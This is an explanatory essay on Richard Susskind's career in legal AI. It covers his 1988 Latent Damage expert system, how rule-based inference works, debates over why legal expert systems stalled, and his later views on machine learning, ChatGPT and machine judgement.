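# Richard Susskind on the history of AI, from expert systems to machine learning

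## The Latent Damage System and how rule-based AI works

Richard Susskind is a British writer and adviser on law and technology. He studied law at Glasgow, wrote an Oxford doctorate on artificial intelligence (AI) and law between 1983 and 1986, and then joined the accountants Ernst & Whinney in the City of London. From 1998 to 2023 he advised the Lord Chief Justice, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, on information technology. His books run from *Expert Systems in Law* (1987) to *How to Think About AI* (2025), a period in which the technology people call "AI" changed almost completely.

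In the 1980s, "AI" often meant an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice by applying rules that people have written down from experts or legal texts. Because people entered every rule, they can identify the one that produced an answer. Today "AI" mostly means machine learning, in which developers fit a system to data instead of writing its rules by hand. According to Colorado Lawyer (2024), a computer starts from a guess, adjusts it to reduce the error, and repeats the adjustment a huge number of times until the mathematical model reaches its target. Nobody designs the resulting model line by line, so its developers generally cannot explain how it works.

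Susskind helped to build the Latent Damage System of 1988, one of the first expert systems that lawyers could buy, and has talked about it ever since. *Book Review* (2015), published by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), covers a book he released that year and jokes that the system still got "more name checks than Lionel Messi during a Barcelona game".

### Inside an expert system

An expert system has two main parts. The rule base holds the knowledge as if-then statements. The inference engine applies those statements to the facts a user supplies. Because the two are separate, a software company can sell an engine with an empty rule base, known as a shell, and leave the customer to add rules about tax law or car repair.

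Researchers at Imperial College London turned the British Nationality Act into rules of this kind in the 1980s. Philip Leith, a Belfast law professor and long-standing critic of the approach, reproduces one of them in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010). In plain English, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act took effect and one parent was a British citizen at the time of the birth.

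Suppose a user wants to know whether Anna is a citizen. The engine searches the rule base for a rule with that conclusion, then checks the rule's conditions. No rule can establish where Anna was born, so the program prompts the user for the answer. Other rules may establish her mother's citizenship, so the engine works through those before returning to the rule about Anna. If every condition holds, the answer is yes. If one fails, the engine tries the next rule with the same conclusion. Programmers call this backward chaining because the engine works from the goal back to the facts. As a result, the user sees only the questions that are relevant to the case.

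The engine also records the rules it has used, and this record is used to explain an expert system's reasoning. The explanations could be thin. John Mawhood, a London lawyer, tried out a commercial employment-law package for *Expert system applications' reviews* (Bannerman, Mawhood and Susskind, 1989) and found that its "why" option only displayed the rule being applied at that moment. He thought that when an adviser asked people a question, they wanted to know other things, such as the range of possible answers and what would follow from each.

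Even a thin explanation is valuable in law. Bench-Capon (1989), in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, imagines someone who has spent years at airports and can guess travellers' nationality from accent, dress and bearing. A program built on those hunches might be very accurate but would be useless for deciding citizenship, because none of the hunches has legal force. A legal answer needs an argument that a court could accept. Machine learning is good at finding correlations of this kind, so the example illustrates what rules offered lawyers that data alone did not.

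### Capper, Susskind and two floppy disks

Latent damage is damage that nobody notices at first, such as a crack in a foundation discovered years after the builder has gone. The law limits how long a person has to sue, and for negligence claims that period began when the damage occurred, even if nobody had noticed it. Hatfield (1989) explains in *Limitation* that an owner could therefore acquire a right to sue a negligent builder without knowing it. Builders, meanwhile, could not be sure how long they stayed liable. Parliament responded with the *Latent Damage Act 1986*, which added new time limits to the old ones and made an already awkward subject harder. The *Book Review* of a 1987 textbook on the new law, in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly*, remarked that one set of facts could now produce no fewer than nine different limitation periods.

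Latent damage law was a promising field for an expert system because it was small, had many interlocking rules and rarely came up in most lawyers' work. Phillip Capper supplied the expertise. He had written the first book on the statute and, according to Leith, had once been a programmer. Susskind was the knowledge engineer, whose job was to get expertise out of people and texts and into rules, a process called knowledge acquisition. The chapter list in Wildy's *Latent Damage Law*, a bookseller's entry for the two men's book about the project, shows the order of work. They began with meetings between expert and engineer, built an early version, acquired the rest of the expertise, represented it as rules and then made the system operational. The book also has an appendix that replies to critics.

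Bench-Capon reports that Capper drew the rules mostly from decided cases rather than copying them from the Act, and that the material needed considerable processing before it became rules. Capper and Susskind used an ordinary software shell called Crystal, whose logic only joined true-or-false statements with words like "and", "or" and "if".

That choice is a little surprising, because Susskind had argued in his 1987 book that a legal inference engine needed deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission. He wrote that the need for it "would seem beyond dispute", yet a year later he was selling a system without it. Bench-Capon explains why the system could work anyway. A lawyer working out a deadline has no power to change the law or to weigh whether it should be different, so the lawyer can treat what the law requires as a fact, and simple logic is enough for reasoning about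 facts.

The legal publisher Butterworths released *Latent Damage Law* in November 1988, advertising two floppy disks and a hardback for £64.50. The program ran on an IBM PC with at least 640 kilobytes of memory. It was intended for competent lawyers who knew the general law of negligence but not the law of latent damage. Susskind estimated that such a lawyer would need five to ten hours to understand the Act and its implications, but only five to ten minutes to reach an answer with the program. Although Susskind was assessing his own product, Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at Liverpool with no stake in the sales, thought that if anything the estimate understated the system's benefit.

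In 2025 Susskind told the hosts of a podcast, published as the American Arbitration Association's *The Systems Will Change Before the Mindsets Do*, that he thought the Latent Damage System was the world's first commercial AI system for lawyers. The other sources support a smaller claim. The publisher's description in Wildy calls it the first such system built in the United Kingdom for lawyers and other professional advisers, and Butterworths called it the first package of its kind, but both descriptions come from people selling the book. A rival employment-law package, which Mawhood tried, cost £295, and its makers claimed to have shipped about 100 copies. It was already in its second year when Bannerman and colleagues reviewed it in 1989, which suggests that it went on sale before November 1988. That package was marketed to employers and personnel managers, however, so it doesn't contradict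 Susskind's claim to the first system for lawyers within Britain. His claim that the system was the first in the world rests on his own recollection.

### The Latent Damage Act as rules

Section 1 of the 1986 Act added two sections to the *Limitation Act 1980* that set time limits for negligence actions over latent damage not involving personal injuries. Both are still in force. Their core can be written as six if-then rules, which paraphrase the statute and are not taken from Capper and Susskind's rule base.

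1. IF the claim is for negligence AND does not concern personal injury, THEN apply rules 2 to 6.
2. IF the damage occurred on date D, THEN the six-year period ends six years after D.
3. IF the claimant first had both the necessary knowledge and a right to sue on date K, AND K is later than D, THEN the three-year period ends three years after K.
4. IF the three-year period ends later than the six-year period, THEN the ordinary deadline is the end of the three-year period; OTHERWISE it is the end of the six-year period.
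5. IF the last negligent act behind the damage took place on date N, THEN the final bar falls fifteen years after N.
6. IF the ordinary deadline falls after the final bar, THEN the last date to sue is the final bar; OTHERWISE it is the ordinary deadline.

Where K is later than D, the whole calculation comes down to one line:

last date to sue = the earlier of (N + 15 years) and (the later of D + 6 years and K + 3 years)

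In this example, an engineer negligently designs a foundation on 1 March 1987. The damage occurs on 1 June 1988, and the owner discovers it on 1 July 1995. The engine starts from rule 6, which needs the ordinary deadline and the final bar. To find the deadline, it goes to rule 4 and then to rules 2 and 3, where it prompts the user for the dates of damage and discovery. To find the bar, it goes to rule 5 and prompts the user for the date of the negligent act. The second column of dates below shows the result if the owner discovers the damage six years later, on 1 July 2001.

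| Step | Discovery on 1 July 1995 | Discovery on 1 July 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Six years from the damage | 1 June 1994 | 1 June 1994 |
| Three years from discovery | 1 July 1998 | 1 July 2004 |
| Ordinary deadline (the later of the two) | 1 July 1998 | 1 July 2004 |
| Fifteen years from the negligent act | 1 March 2002 | 1 March 2002 |
| **Last date to sue** | **1 July 1998** | **1 March 2002** |

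If the owner discovers the damage in 1995, the six-year period has already run out, but the three-year rule revives the claim. If the owner discovers it in 2001, they have only eight months to claim instead of three years, because the fifteen-year limit in section 14B of the *Limitation Act 1980* overrides the other two periods. This limit applies even if the owner has discovered nothing. An owner who first learned of the damage in April 2002 would have lost the claim the month before.

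The arithmetic is easy, but the date K can be hard to determine. Under section 14A of the *Limitation Act 1980*, the three-year clock starts only when the claimant knows enough about the damage for a reasonable person to think it worth suing over, knows that it is attributable to the act in question, and knows who the defendant is. This includes what the claimant might reasonably have been expected to find out, with an expert's help if necessary. Suppose cracks had been visible since 1 July 1993, and a sensible owner would have called in a surveyor that day and learned the rest. Then K moves back two years and the last date to sue becomes 1 July 1996. The program will calculate either deadline correctly, but the lawyer using it has to determine which K is right by deciding what a sensible owner would have done.

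### Over two million paths

Capper and Susskind's system covered much more than these six rules. It dealt with claims in contract as well as negligence, and the Act has other rules, such as a right to sue for people who buy a property after it has been damaged and an extension for claimants under a disability. Susskind described the system to the American Arbitration Association as a huge decision tree with over two million paths.

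The two million paths came from legislation that Leith puts at six pages. Each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of paths, so 21 questions give 2 to the power of 21, which is 2,097,152. If each question also allows "don't know" as an answer, 14 questions are more than enough, since 3 to the power of 14 is about 4.8 million. Real decision trees are lopsided (some answers end the consultation at once, others open up a fresh line of questions), so the true number of questions was probably higher, though it could still have been a few dozen. Capper and Susskind didn't have to write out each path, because the paths followed from combinations of the rules they wrote.

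Nobody could have checked all the paths by hand either. At one path a minute, eight hours every working day, the job would take about sixteen years. This may explain why, as Bench-Capon reports, the system's output sometimes surprised Capper himself, though on reflection he decided that the system was right. His rules, applied without fatigue or forgetfulness, led to conclusions he had not reached himself. This is a single anecdote, and Capper was judging the results of his own rules, but the ability to reach such conclusions is a real strength of the method.

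### Routine cases and the rest

The best evidence for that strength comes from a more routine program, a rule-based system that helped clerks at the Department of Social Security tell people what retirement pension to expect. Bench-Capon notes that individual cases were not hard, but the old manual process had gone wrong because there were a great many interacting rules and clerks tended to overlook the ones that rarely applied, which a machine does not do. The department had over 300,000 cases a year, and the system paid back its development cost in less than a year. The department still handled people who had worked abroad by hand because their records were more complicated. The system always gave the same answer for the same facts, and anyone who doubted an answer could trace how it was reached.

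The pensions department could spot its awkward cases in advance, but a lawyer often can't. Bench-Capon's example is a rule that lets people claim a benefit late if they had "good cause". Past cases might establish that someone ill at home has good cause, unless they live with a person who could reasonably be expected to post the claim for them. They might also establish that a twelve-year-old counts as such a person and a three-year-old does not. No rule would then cover a claimant who lives with a six-year-old, and someone writing one would need to know a good deal about children, and perhaps how far away the post box is.

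Lawyers call such terms open-textured, meaning that no definition settles every case in advance. Popple (1990), in *Legal Expert Systems*, saw two ways for a system's builders to deal with them. They could turn the decided cases into more rules, which would contain open-textured terms of their own, or they could ask the user. Capper and Susskind turned many cases into rules and left the hard questions to the user. As Popple points out, relying on the user is satisfactory only if the user is a legal expert, which is why it mattered so much that Butterworths was selling to lawyers. In his introduction to the reviews by Bannerman and colleagues, Susskind observed more generally that anyone who seriously needs an expert system is, for that reason, badly placed to judge how good it is.

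Susskind made only small claims for the technology at this stage. In *Expert Systems in Law* (1987), he found no obstacle in legal theory to rule-based systems "of limited scope". Ennals (1989), reviewing the book, called his claims "always modest".

Sometimes the people who built a system anticipated the user's facts but not the reason for asking. Keith Bannerman, a barrister, could not fault the law in the employment package and gave it an upper second class degree. Mawhood noticed that it did not distinguish between an employer who was thinking of sacking someone and one who had already done it. An employer who had already sacked someone, and had quite possibly bought the software for that reason, would learn from the program that he should not sack anyone without a proper investigation.

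## Why expert systems stalled in law

The Latent Damage System was one of the few legal expert systems on the market. In *Critical note—artificial intelligence and legal reasoning*, a book review from the late 1980s, Susskind counted around 30 sustained research projects on AI and law but found commercially viable expert systems "exceptionally thin on the ground". People in the field expected profits in the 1990s, but progress stalled. Susskind attributes this mainly to money and timing, while Leith thinks the whole enterprise rested on a mistaken picture of law.

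### Cost, billing and the web

The fullest explanation is in Susskind and Susskind (2017), *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?*, a lecture Richard gave with his son Daniel, an economist. In his passage on the 1980s, Richard said that expert systems were costly to build and that law firms had little reason to want them. Competitors weren't undercutting one another, and a firm that charged by the hour would lose fees if a job took minutes. But "what actually probably killed AI in the professions was the web", he said, because it was an easier and cheaper way to provide legal guidance, which people could read for free. He seems to have kept to this view. According to getAbstract's *How to Think About AI*, a commercial summary of his 2025 book, he blames the stall of the 1990s partly on the web, which drew attention towards more accessible technology.

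The web may explain why firms gave up on expert systems, but it can't explain why the systems had earned so little before it arrived. *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law* drew on a report Susskind had submitted to the Council of Europe in January 1990, before the public had access to the web. He already described returns on investment as low, except for programs in the United States that assembled legal documents from templates.

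Hourly billing better explains the timing. In 1990 Susskind counted speed as a selling point, because a firm could adopt "value-billing", charging what a task used to cost and keeping the savings. By 2017 he blamed hourly billing for the lack of demand. Berman and Hafner, who supported legal expert systems, had already warned in *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence to Help Solve the Crisis* (1989) that time billing discouraged lawyers from using anything that cut their billable hours. They cited Morrison's study of private law firms, which found that institutional barriers were a major cause of the slow growth.

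Susskind's 1990 list of obstacles was longer and more practical. Few people knew enough about both law and computing to work as knowledge engineers. Developers had no standard method and, outside document assembly, no commercial software designed for legal expert systems. They also found it very hard to test whether a system's rules were right. Knowledge acquisition took specialists a great deal of time, and they were reluctant to give up hours they could bill. Hourly billing therefore discouraged experts from helping to build the systems and lawyers from using them.

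Susskind also often discusses expertise that people cannot put into words, but he doesn't present it as a cause of the stall. Susskind and Susskind (2018) recall in *The Future of the Professions* that a chess champion who tried to explain his play would have resorted to intuition, which gave a programmer nothing to work from. In the lecture, Richard called this a "happy conclusion" for the 1980s, since programs would follow the rules and people would supply the insight. The belief limited what developers attempted, but it doesn't explain why lawyers failed to buy systems for problems that experts could explain.

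Susskind also does not blame the cost of keeping rules up to date in any of these accounts, though he advised developers to document their rule bases with maintenance in mind. Shadbolt (2022), in *From So Simple a Beginning*, blames both that cost and inflated expectations for the wider disenchantment with expert systems. Law was probably more exposed to this problem than most fields, because a single new judgment can change a rule.

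### What Susskind thought rules could settle

Susskind's early confidence rested on a theory of legal reasoning. In his 1986 thesis, which he revised into the book *Expert Systems in Law*, he emphasised that anyone who builds a legal expert system makes assumptions about what law is and how lawyers reason. He set out his own assumptions more briefly in the book review and the 1990 paper.

Legal philosophers distinguish clear cases from hard ones. A case can be hard because it depends on an open-textured term such as "good cause", because two rules conflict, or because a court has to consider the purpose of a statute or a principle such as "no man may profit from his own wrong". Susskind accepted that the expert systems of the day could not reason from principle, policy or purpose, and he left those questions to people. He also wanted the user to be a lawyer, or at least someone legally informed,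 who would treat the program as an assistant.

Susskind argued that people still need help with clear cases, because a case can be clear to a specialist and "usually hopelessly difficult" for everyone else. He called these "clear cases of the expert domain". The Latent Damage System dealt with such cases, so it could be worth buying even if it never answered a question on which experts disagreed.

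The book under review described a more ambitious program, which Anne Gardner had written at Stanford. It was designed to identify on its own which questions about the formation of a contract were hard. If competing rules led to different conclusions, for example, the program classed the question as hard and left it for a person. But the user had to enter the facts in a formal language, and Susskind called her representation of the sale of a carload of salt "daunting". He thought a commercial system should instead ask plain questions and rely on the user's intelligence.

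### Law as an argument

Leith began a doctorate on legal expert systems in about 1981, but he turned against them and in 1986 published an attack called *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. The argument reached *The Guardian*. He describes his 2010 article as a personal view and something of a rerun of his old arguments, and admits that the tone of the 1986 paper was "perhaps less measured" than it could have been.

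Leith's deepest objection is that there is no agreed body of law for an expert to hand over. He argues that a legal position develops in confrontation with an opposing one, and that it depends on the facts each side can prove and on who is judging. He found it ludicrous to imagine two users of expert systems in court, each waving a printout in their favour. He and a colleague, John Morison, had interviewed barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of legal rules, and one told them that success in almost every case depended on the judge.

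He blames the law schools of the time for encouraging the mistake. Their staff had learned from the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that most law is settled and that doubt arises only at the edges, a view that suited rule-based software well. In *Is Legal Knowledge Regressing (Thanks to AI)?*, Samuel (2023) similarly complains that some more recent work on AI and law rests on old and discredited ideas of legal knowledge.

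Leith's evidence comes from interviews with barristers, who spend much of their time on disputes nobody has managed to settle. They therefore see far more hard cases than a solicitor checking a deadline. A client who learns that the time limit ran out ten years ago will probably never meet a barrister. The interviews are good evidence about litigation but much weaker evidence about the routine advice Susskind had in mind.

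Still, some supporters of expert systems agreed with part of the criticism. Berman and Hafner wrote that lawyers base their decisions on how judges and juries will apply the rules, not on what the rules "say". Their remedy was to write rules about that behaviour. They described how Peterson and Waterman had interviewed lawyers and insurance claims adjusters to find out how they valued a claim. In Berman and Hafner's illustration, a home buyer loses $30,000 when the house floods. The buyer has an 80% chance of winning but bears 30% of the responsibility. The characters involved raise the claim's value by 10%, and timing and strategy lower it by 10%.

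settlement value = $30,000 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 1.1 × 0.9 = $16,632

A program like this doesn't assume that the law is settled, so Leith's objection to Hart still leaves rules available as a technique. But the figures are only as good as the experts' guesses. One sample rule increases a "sympathy factor" by 10% of the loss if the buyer has never owned a home.

### If, then and the British Nationality Act

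Leith's example of bad logic is Imperial College's British Nationality Act program. He cites the logician Susan Haack, who reports the philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that "if ... then" is a "definitely wrong" reading of the logical symbol. In standard logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, but people drafting statutes don't use "if" this way. Suppose Anna was born in Leeds. Then "if Anna was born in Paris, she is a British citizen" and "if Anna was born in Paris, she is not a British citizen" are both true in standard logic.

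This probably matters less than Leith suggests. An inference engine draws no conclusion from a rule whose condition is false, and Leith gives no example of a person whose citizenship the program would get wrong. His more serious complaint is that translating legislation into logic removes the social context in which judges interpret it, and that no one has justified this loss.

The logic programmers replied, although this account of their side comes mostly from Leith. Robert Kowalski, the central figure at Imperial, answered in *The Guardian* in 1987. In 2002 his colleague Marek Sergot wrote a portrait of him in which, according to Leith, Sergot found Leith wrong on nearly every count. Sergot had argued in 1982 that law contains large sets of complex rules that suit logical analysis, and that these rules can run as a program once they are expressed in logic. In 2001 Kowalski admitted that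 logic programming had failed to meet some of its most ambitious promises. He was conceding that programmers had preferred languages such as Java, and he said nothing in that passage about whether logic could represent a statute, though Leith takes it as an admission of defeat.

### Users, liability and public money

Leith is more persuasive when he argues that developers never studied what users needed from an expert system. Mycin, a Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics, worked in the laboratory but went unused on the wards. One of its developers concluded that experts would ignore a tool that didn't help them work the way they wanted. In Britain, David Bainbridge's rule-based program to help magistrates with sentencing never got past the demonstration stage. Susskind also warned in his 1990 paper that expert systems were too often "solutions looking for problems".

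Many judges in British Columbia did find a computer program quite useful, but it gave them sentencing statistics instead of advice. Berman and Hafner describe a database of more than 40,000 sentencing decisions that went into use in late 1987. A judge entered the crime and four facts about the defendant (age group, sex, marital status and whether there was a previous serious conviction), and the program displayed how often courts had imposed each kind of sentence in matching cases. It contained no rules about the right sentence. The two projects were in different countries, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that judges were more willing to look up what their colleagues had done than to take a program's advice.

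Susskind and Leith largely agree on liability. Leith says the early hope of giving legal advice directly to the public soon disappeared, partly because fear of liability deterred sellers. In 1990 Susskind noted that no court had yet decided who was responsible for an expert system's bad advice. Such a system seemed to fall between a professional adviser and a textbook, and he expected the uncertainty to hold back development.

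Leith last criticises the Alvey Programme, a British government scheme of the 1980s that spent about £200 million of public money on computing research and drew almost as much from industry. He argues that researchers shaped their projects to suit the funders, who favoured logic programming, and that work on legal search engines and citation systems declined as a result. He doesn't say how much of the £200 million went to law. Alvey's director, Brian Oakley, criticised the government for not pushing industry to turn the research into products. Leith replies that industry was right to stay away, because none of the fields Alvey backed had become central to computing even 25 years later. One of his examples was natural language processing, the field that later produced ChatGPT, so companies' lack of interest in 1990 was poor evidence that an idea had no future.

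### Who used the systems

Neither man gives sales or usage figures for the Latent Damage System, and the evidence about other expert systems is patchy. Leith says researchers described many legal expert systems that the public never had a chance to test. He quotes Ostberg, Whitaker and Amick, who in 1988 found very few expert systems of any kind in operation worldwide. He also notes that the developers of Dendral, a chemistry program, took users' silence about their results as a sign of success. Shadbolt, by contrast, says expert systems were widely used in the 1980s and early 1990s, in sectors from medicine to aerospace. Companies may have put many of these systems into service after 1988, but his short history doesn't say how many there were.

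Offices with salaried staff and many similar cases offer a rough test of the two explanations. Expert systems should have done well there if cost and hourly billing were the main problem, but failed there too if the main problem was a false picture of law. The Department of Social Security's pensions system, which quickly paid for itself, fits the first explanation, as does Project Pericles at Harvard Law School, which used an expert system in representing poor tenants. Berman and Hafner report that tenants received more help, that the help was more effective, and that landlords had to pay their own lawyers more as a result. They give no figures, but these tenants had opponents, so the system was useful in the kind of contest that Leith thought rules could not handle.

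Leith maintains that supposedly working legal expert systems turn out to be unused, overpromoted and not much different from "a list of boxes to tick". But the pensions system was in use, and a clerk with a huge caseload may need a reliable list of boxes. Susskind's explanation works better for routine advice of this kind, while Leith's better accounts for why nobody went on to provide the cheap, general legal advice that many researchers had promised.

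### The web as the same project

In the first half of the 1990s, while working at the law firm Masons, Susskind was "bowled over by the web". He didn't see it as a break with his earlier work. In a post on Oxford University Press's blog, he explains that many specialists in the 1980s defined expert systems by their architecture, such as rules or neural networks. He defined them by their function, as computer applications meant to make scarce legal expertise more widely available and accessible. By that definition, a website that gives legal advice or drafts a document continues the work of the 1980s, whatever software it runs on.

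Susskind's 1990 paper states the goal of the field in almost the same words, so he didn't invent the definition afterwards to rescue a failed technology. The definition fits poorly with his later remark that the web killed AI in the professions. The two are consistent only if the web killed the technique but not the aim.

What counts as a success also depends on the definition of an expert system. Leith discusses NHS Direct, a British health website that took parents through yes-or-no questions about a sick child, and calls it at most "a distant relative" of an expert system because it was only a simple decision tree. By Susskind's definition, the website did the same job as an expert system, and he has described his own Latent Damage System as a big decision tree.

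## What Susskind says he failed to foresee

Susskind expected computers to give people legal guidance, as they now do, but not in this way or this soon. He had already admitted to being wrong about chess. In the 2017 lecture by Susskind and Susskind, Richard recalled how IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In the 1980s, he said, "we thought that would never happen". The 2018 paper by Susskind and Susskind is blunter: "we wrongly imagined this sort of victory was impossible". Although both men wrote the paper, "we" can only mean Richard and his colleagues here, because Daniel did not join him in this work until 2010.

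In his 2025 interview with the American Arbitration Association, Susskind said that in the 1980s and 1990s he and others didn't really "conceive of anything like the power and the flexibility of generative AI", the kind that produces text or images on request. He said it had happened "far more quickly than I and others had anticipated". Asked whether it had changed his views, he answered yes and no, because he thought he and others had broadly predicted that systems would guide non-experts. His writing from 1990 supports this.

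Richard and Daniel both describe the belief behind the mistake about chess. In the lecture, Richard said that he and his colleagues thought a computer could perform at a high level only if someone drew a big decision tree of an expert's reasoning and put it in the machine. At a 2019 conference covered by HR Magazine, Daniel attributed the same belief to AI builders of the 1980s in general, and he made the same point in a 2025 talk covered by UNLEASH (2025).

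Susskind attributed the mistake to computing speed: "What we had not banked on was this exponential increase in processing power." But he told the same audience that Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, had predicted this growth 52 years earlier. A doubling every two years makes 17 doublings between 1988 and 2022, or about a 130,000-fold increase, which anyone could have calculated in 1988. His colleagues seem to have missed that processing power could substitute for an expert's explanation.

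### From Deep Blue to ChatGPT

Deep Blue chose its moves by searching through the legal moves from the current position, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It scored the positions at the end of each line and picked the move that left it best placed against the strongest defence. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking seven turns ahead (counting both players' turns) means examining about 64 billion positions (35 to the power of 7). At Deep Blue's top speed, which the Susskinds put at 330 million moves a second, that takes a little over three minutes, roughly what a player can spend on a tournament move. Deep Blue searched further than this because it skipped lines that could not affect its choice.

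IBM's engineers, with help from grandmasters, wrote most of Deep Blue's scoring and its library of opening moves by hand, and the system used no machine learning. Richard told his audience that Kasparov lost to "brute processing power, lots of data, and clever algorithms", and he takes the match to show that a machine can beat an expert without reasoning like one. He is right about the search, since he estimates that a good player can keep only about 100 moves in mind. But the scoring drew on what chess masters could explain, so their explanations were still useful, and the search made up for what they left out.

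Some people in the 1980s thought such a machine was possible. According to the history website Bunk, IBM started work on Deep Blue in 1989, a year after Butterworths began selling the Latent Damage System.

IBM's next famous machine, Watson, beat the two best players of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, a history of AI after the 1980s, explains that Watson searched millions of documents for phrases statistically similar to the clue. Susskind likes to cite the philosopher John Searle, who wrote afterwards that Watson did not know it had won. Susskind calls Watson "a non-thinking machine" and takes it to show that a computer can outperform people without being conscious. Unlike most legal problems, however, a quiz clue has a short answer that someone has usually already written down.

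AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. It used neural networks, which are layers of adjustable numbers that a training program tunes on examples. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, while a search explored how play might continue from the suggested moves. The networks learned first from human games and then from games the program played against itself. Daniel said in the lecture that until shortly before the match most specialists had thought such a win was about a decade away. Richard was more struck by the program's moves, some of which no human had ever thought of, so a system that only copied experts could not have found them.

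OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a machine-learning system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI trained the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. Daniel Susskind (2026), in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence*, says that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while TikTok took nine. In *How to Think About AI*, Richard Susskind calls ChatGPT "the most remarkable breakthrough in my 40 years of working on AI" (quoted in Gibb, 2025, *Controlling AI is the great challenge of our age*).

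In the interview he stressed its range. A single system could draft, summarise and analyse documents, answer legal questions and do legal research, though "often in error". Deep Blue could only play chess, and the Latent Damage System covered one small area of law. This may be why he mentioned flexibility as well as power in his 2025 admission, when in 2017 he had spoken only of processing power.

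### The AI fallacy

The Susskinds use the term "AI fallacy" for the old belief that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think. They argue against it in four steps.

1. Experts often cannot explain how they do their best work.
2. Builders in the 1980s knew only one method, which was to turn an expert's explanation into rules, so they assumed that machines could not do what experts could not explain.
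3. Later systems did some of that work as well as experts or better, without anyone's explanation.
4. The limit therefore lay in the method and not in machines.

This is a good argument against the word "only", because a single counterexample, such as Deep Blue, is enough to refute it. But it doesn't show that every task can be done a second way. Someone still has to build a system for each kind of work and measure how well it does, and measuring is easier in chess, where the rules determine who has won.

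Richard Susskind's main legal example in 2017 was narrow. Lex Machina, a program that began at Stanford, predicted who would win patent cases, using more than 100,000 case records that included the judge, the law firms and the size of the claim. He cited claims that it did this more accurately than many lawyers. ChatGPT was much better evidence that the argument applied to legal work in general.

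Machine learning can draw on experts' records even when the experts can't explain their judgments. A dermatologist may be unable to say what makes a mole look dangerous, but a system can learn from past photographs and diagnoses. The Susskinds describe a Stanford system that compared a new photograph with 129,450 past cases and matched leading dermatologists at telling whether a lesion was cancerous. Language models similarly learn from what people have written. These systems depend heavily on what experts have produced, though they don't follow experts' reasoning.

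The AI fallacy also leaves out a reason some early builders had for preferring rules. A reviewer for The Critic interviewed Donald Michie, a wartime code-breaker who became a pioneer of British AI, in 1985, and Michie said that AI was about "making machines more fathomable and more under the control of human beings". Someone with that aim might choose rules even if they knew another method would perform better.

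### Process and outcome

Susskind thinks the fallacy reflects a more general disagreement between process-thinkers, who care about how a system works, and outcome-thinkers, who care about what it delivers. His examples, according to LLRX's *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers* (2025), are the linguist Noam Chomsky, who thinks today's AI is close to worthless, and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, who praised it highly.

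Susskind firmly believes that outcomes matter most. In a 2018 essay for the British Academy, he recalled telling two thousand neurosurgeons that patients want health, not neurosurgeons. His legal example was the online court, where the parties send evidence and arguments electronically to a human judge. Since this process has no closing speeches, a machine doesn't need to be able to give one.

In the essay, Susskind concedes three limits. Some ways of working might be valuable in themselves, although he struggled to think of one. A new method has to be sustainable, and may need part of the old system to keep it going. Clients may also want something other than what they need. Sustainability seems especially relevant to language models, since they learned law from the writing of lawyers and judges.

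The historian Janet Abbate complains in her review of *How to Think About AI* that Susskind never asks readers to consider how AI could be designed differently (quoted in Naughton, 2026, *Abbate on Susskind on AI*). An outcome-thinker can easily overlook that question, because comparing systems' results means taking their design as given.

Even someone who cares only about a system's results has reason to look at how it produces them. Suppose a rule base and a language model give identical answers about latent damage claims, and Parliament then cuts the fifteen-year limit on those claims to ten. The owner of the rule base would change one number and know exactly which answers it affected. The owner of the language model could give it the new statute, but would then have to test whether it still sometimes applied the old limit.

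### Judgement and uncertainty

Professionals often tell Susskind that a machine cannot exercise judgement. He replies that they should ask what problem judgement solves. People consult an expert because they are uncertain about the facts or the law, and judgement is how humans manage that uncertainty. The relevant test of a machine is therefore whether it can handle uncertainty, rather than whether it judges as people do.

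Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, quotes the 30th anniversary edition of *The Future of Law*, where Susskind writes that machines draw on "oceans of data" while people rely on "modest mini-databases of personal experience", and concludes that "the judgement objection falls away".

He made this argument in the 2017 lecture, but he now makes it more confidently. In 2018 the Susskinds asked whether a machine could handle uncertainty better than a person, and answered that it could "in many cases". In 2026 his answer is "manifestly and absolutely" yes, but he is answering an easier question, whether machines can handle uncertainty at all.

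The word "uncertainty" also covers different problems. A company that wants to know its chances in a patent case needs an estimate of likelihood, which it can get from a large set of past cases. The claimant from the first section who was ill at home with only a six-year-old to post the form faces uncertainty because no one has yet decided whether a child of six counts.

A program might predict a tribunal's decision, which would be useful to the claimant. But the tribunal has to decide whether a six-year-old should count, and a forecast of its own decision gives it no reason to go either way. Susskind's argument is therefore stronger for lawyers who advise on what courts will do than for the courts themselves. A language model could also set out the arguments on each side, but the tribunal would still have to decide whether they were good.

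### What a court owes the loser

Susskind is wary of demands that machines explain themselves, although a court owes the losing party reasons as well as a result. Mlčáková (2025) reports in *Susskind, R.: How to Think About AI*, a Czech review of the book, that he discusses such demands under the AI fallacy, alongside the belief that AI must imitate people.

In the 2025 interview he added that judges aren't transparent either. He said they do not know what happened in their brains when they decided a case, and often give "ostensible reasons" that may not be the actual ones. He argued that people should not expect more from machines than they get from judges. One of his hosts, Bridget McCormack, agreed. She had spent ten years reviewing the decisions of about a thousand judicial officers in Michigan, where she became chief justice, and said she could not explain why some of them had reached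 certain conclusions.

Susskind is probably right about judges' psychology. But written reasons are useful even if they don't record what led the judge to the decision. As long as the court stands by them, the loser can attack them on appeal, a higher court can reject them, and lawyers can apply them to the next case.

This also makes it harder to rule out machine judges. A language model can write reasons too, and an appeal court could examine them the same way. Anyone who still wants a human judge needs a further argument, perhaps that only a person can be held accountable for the decision. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, regards judging as a fundamentally human role that AI should never take over, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

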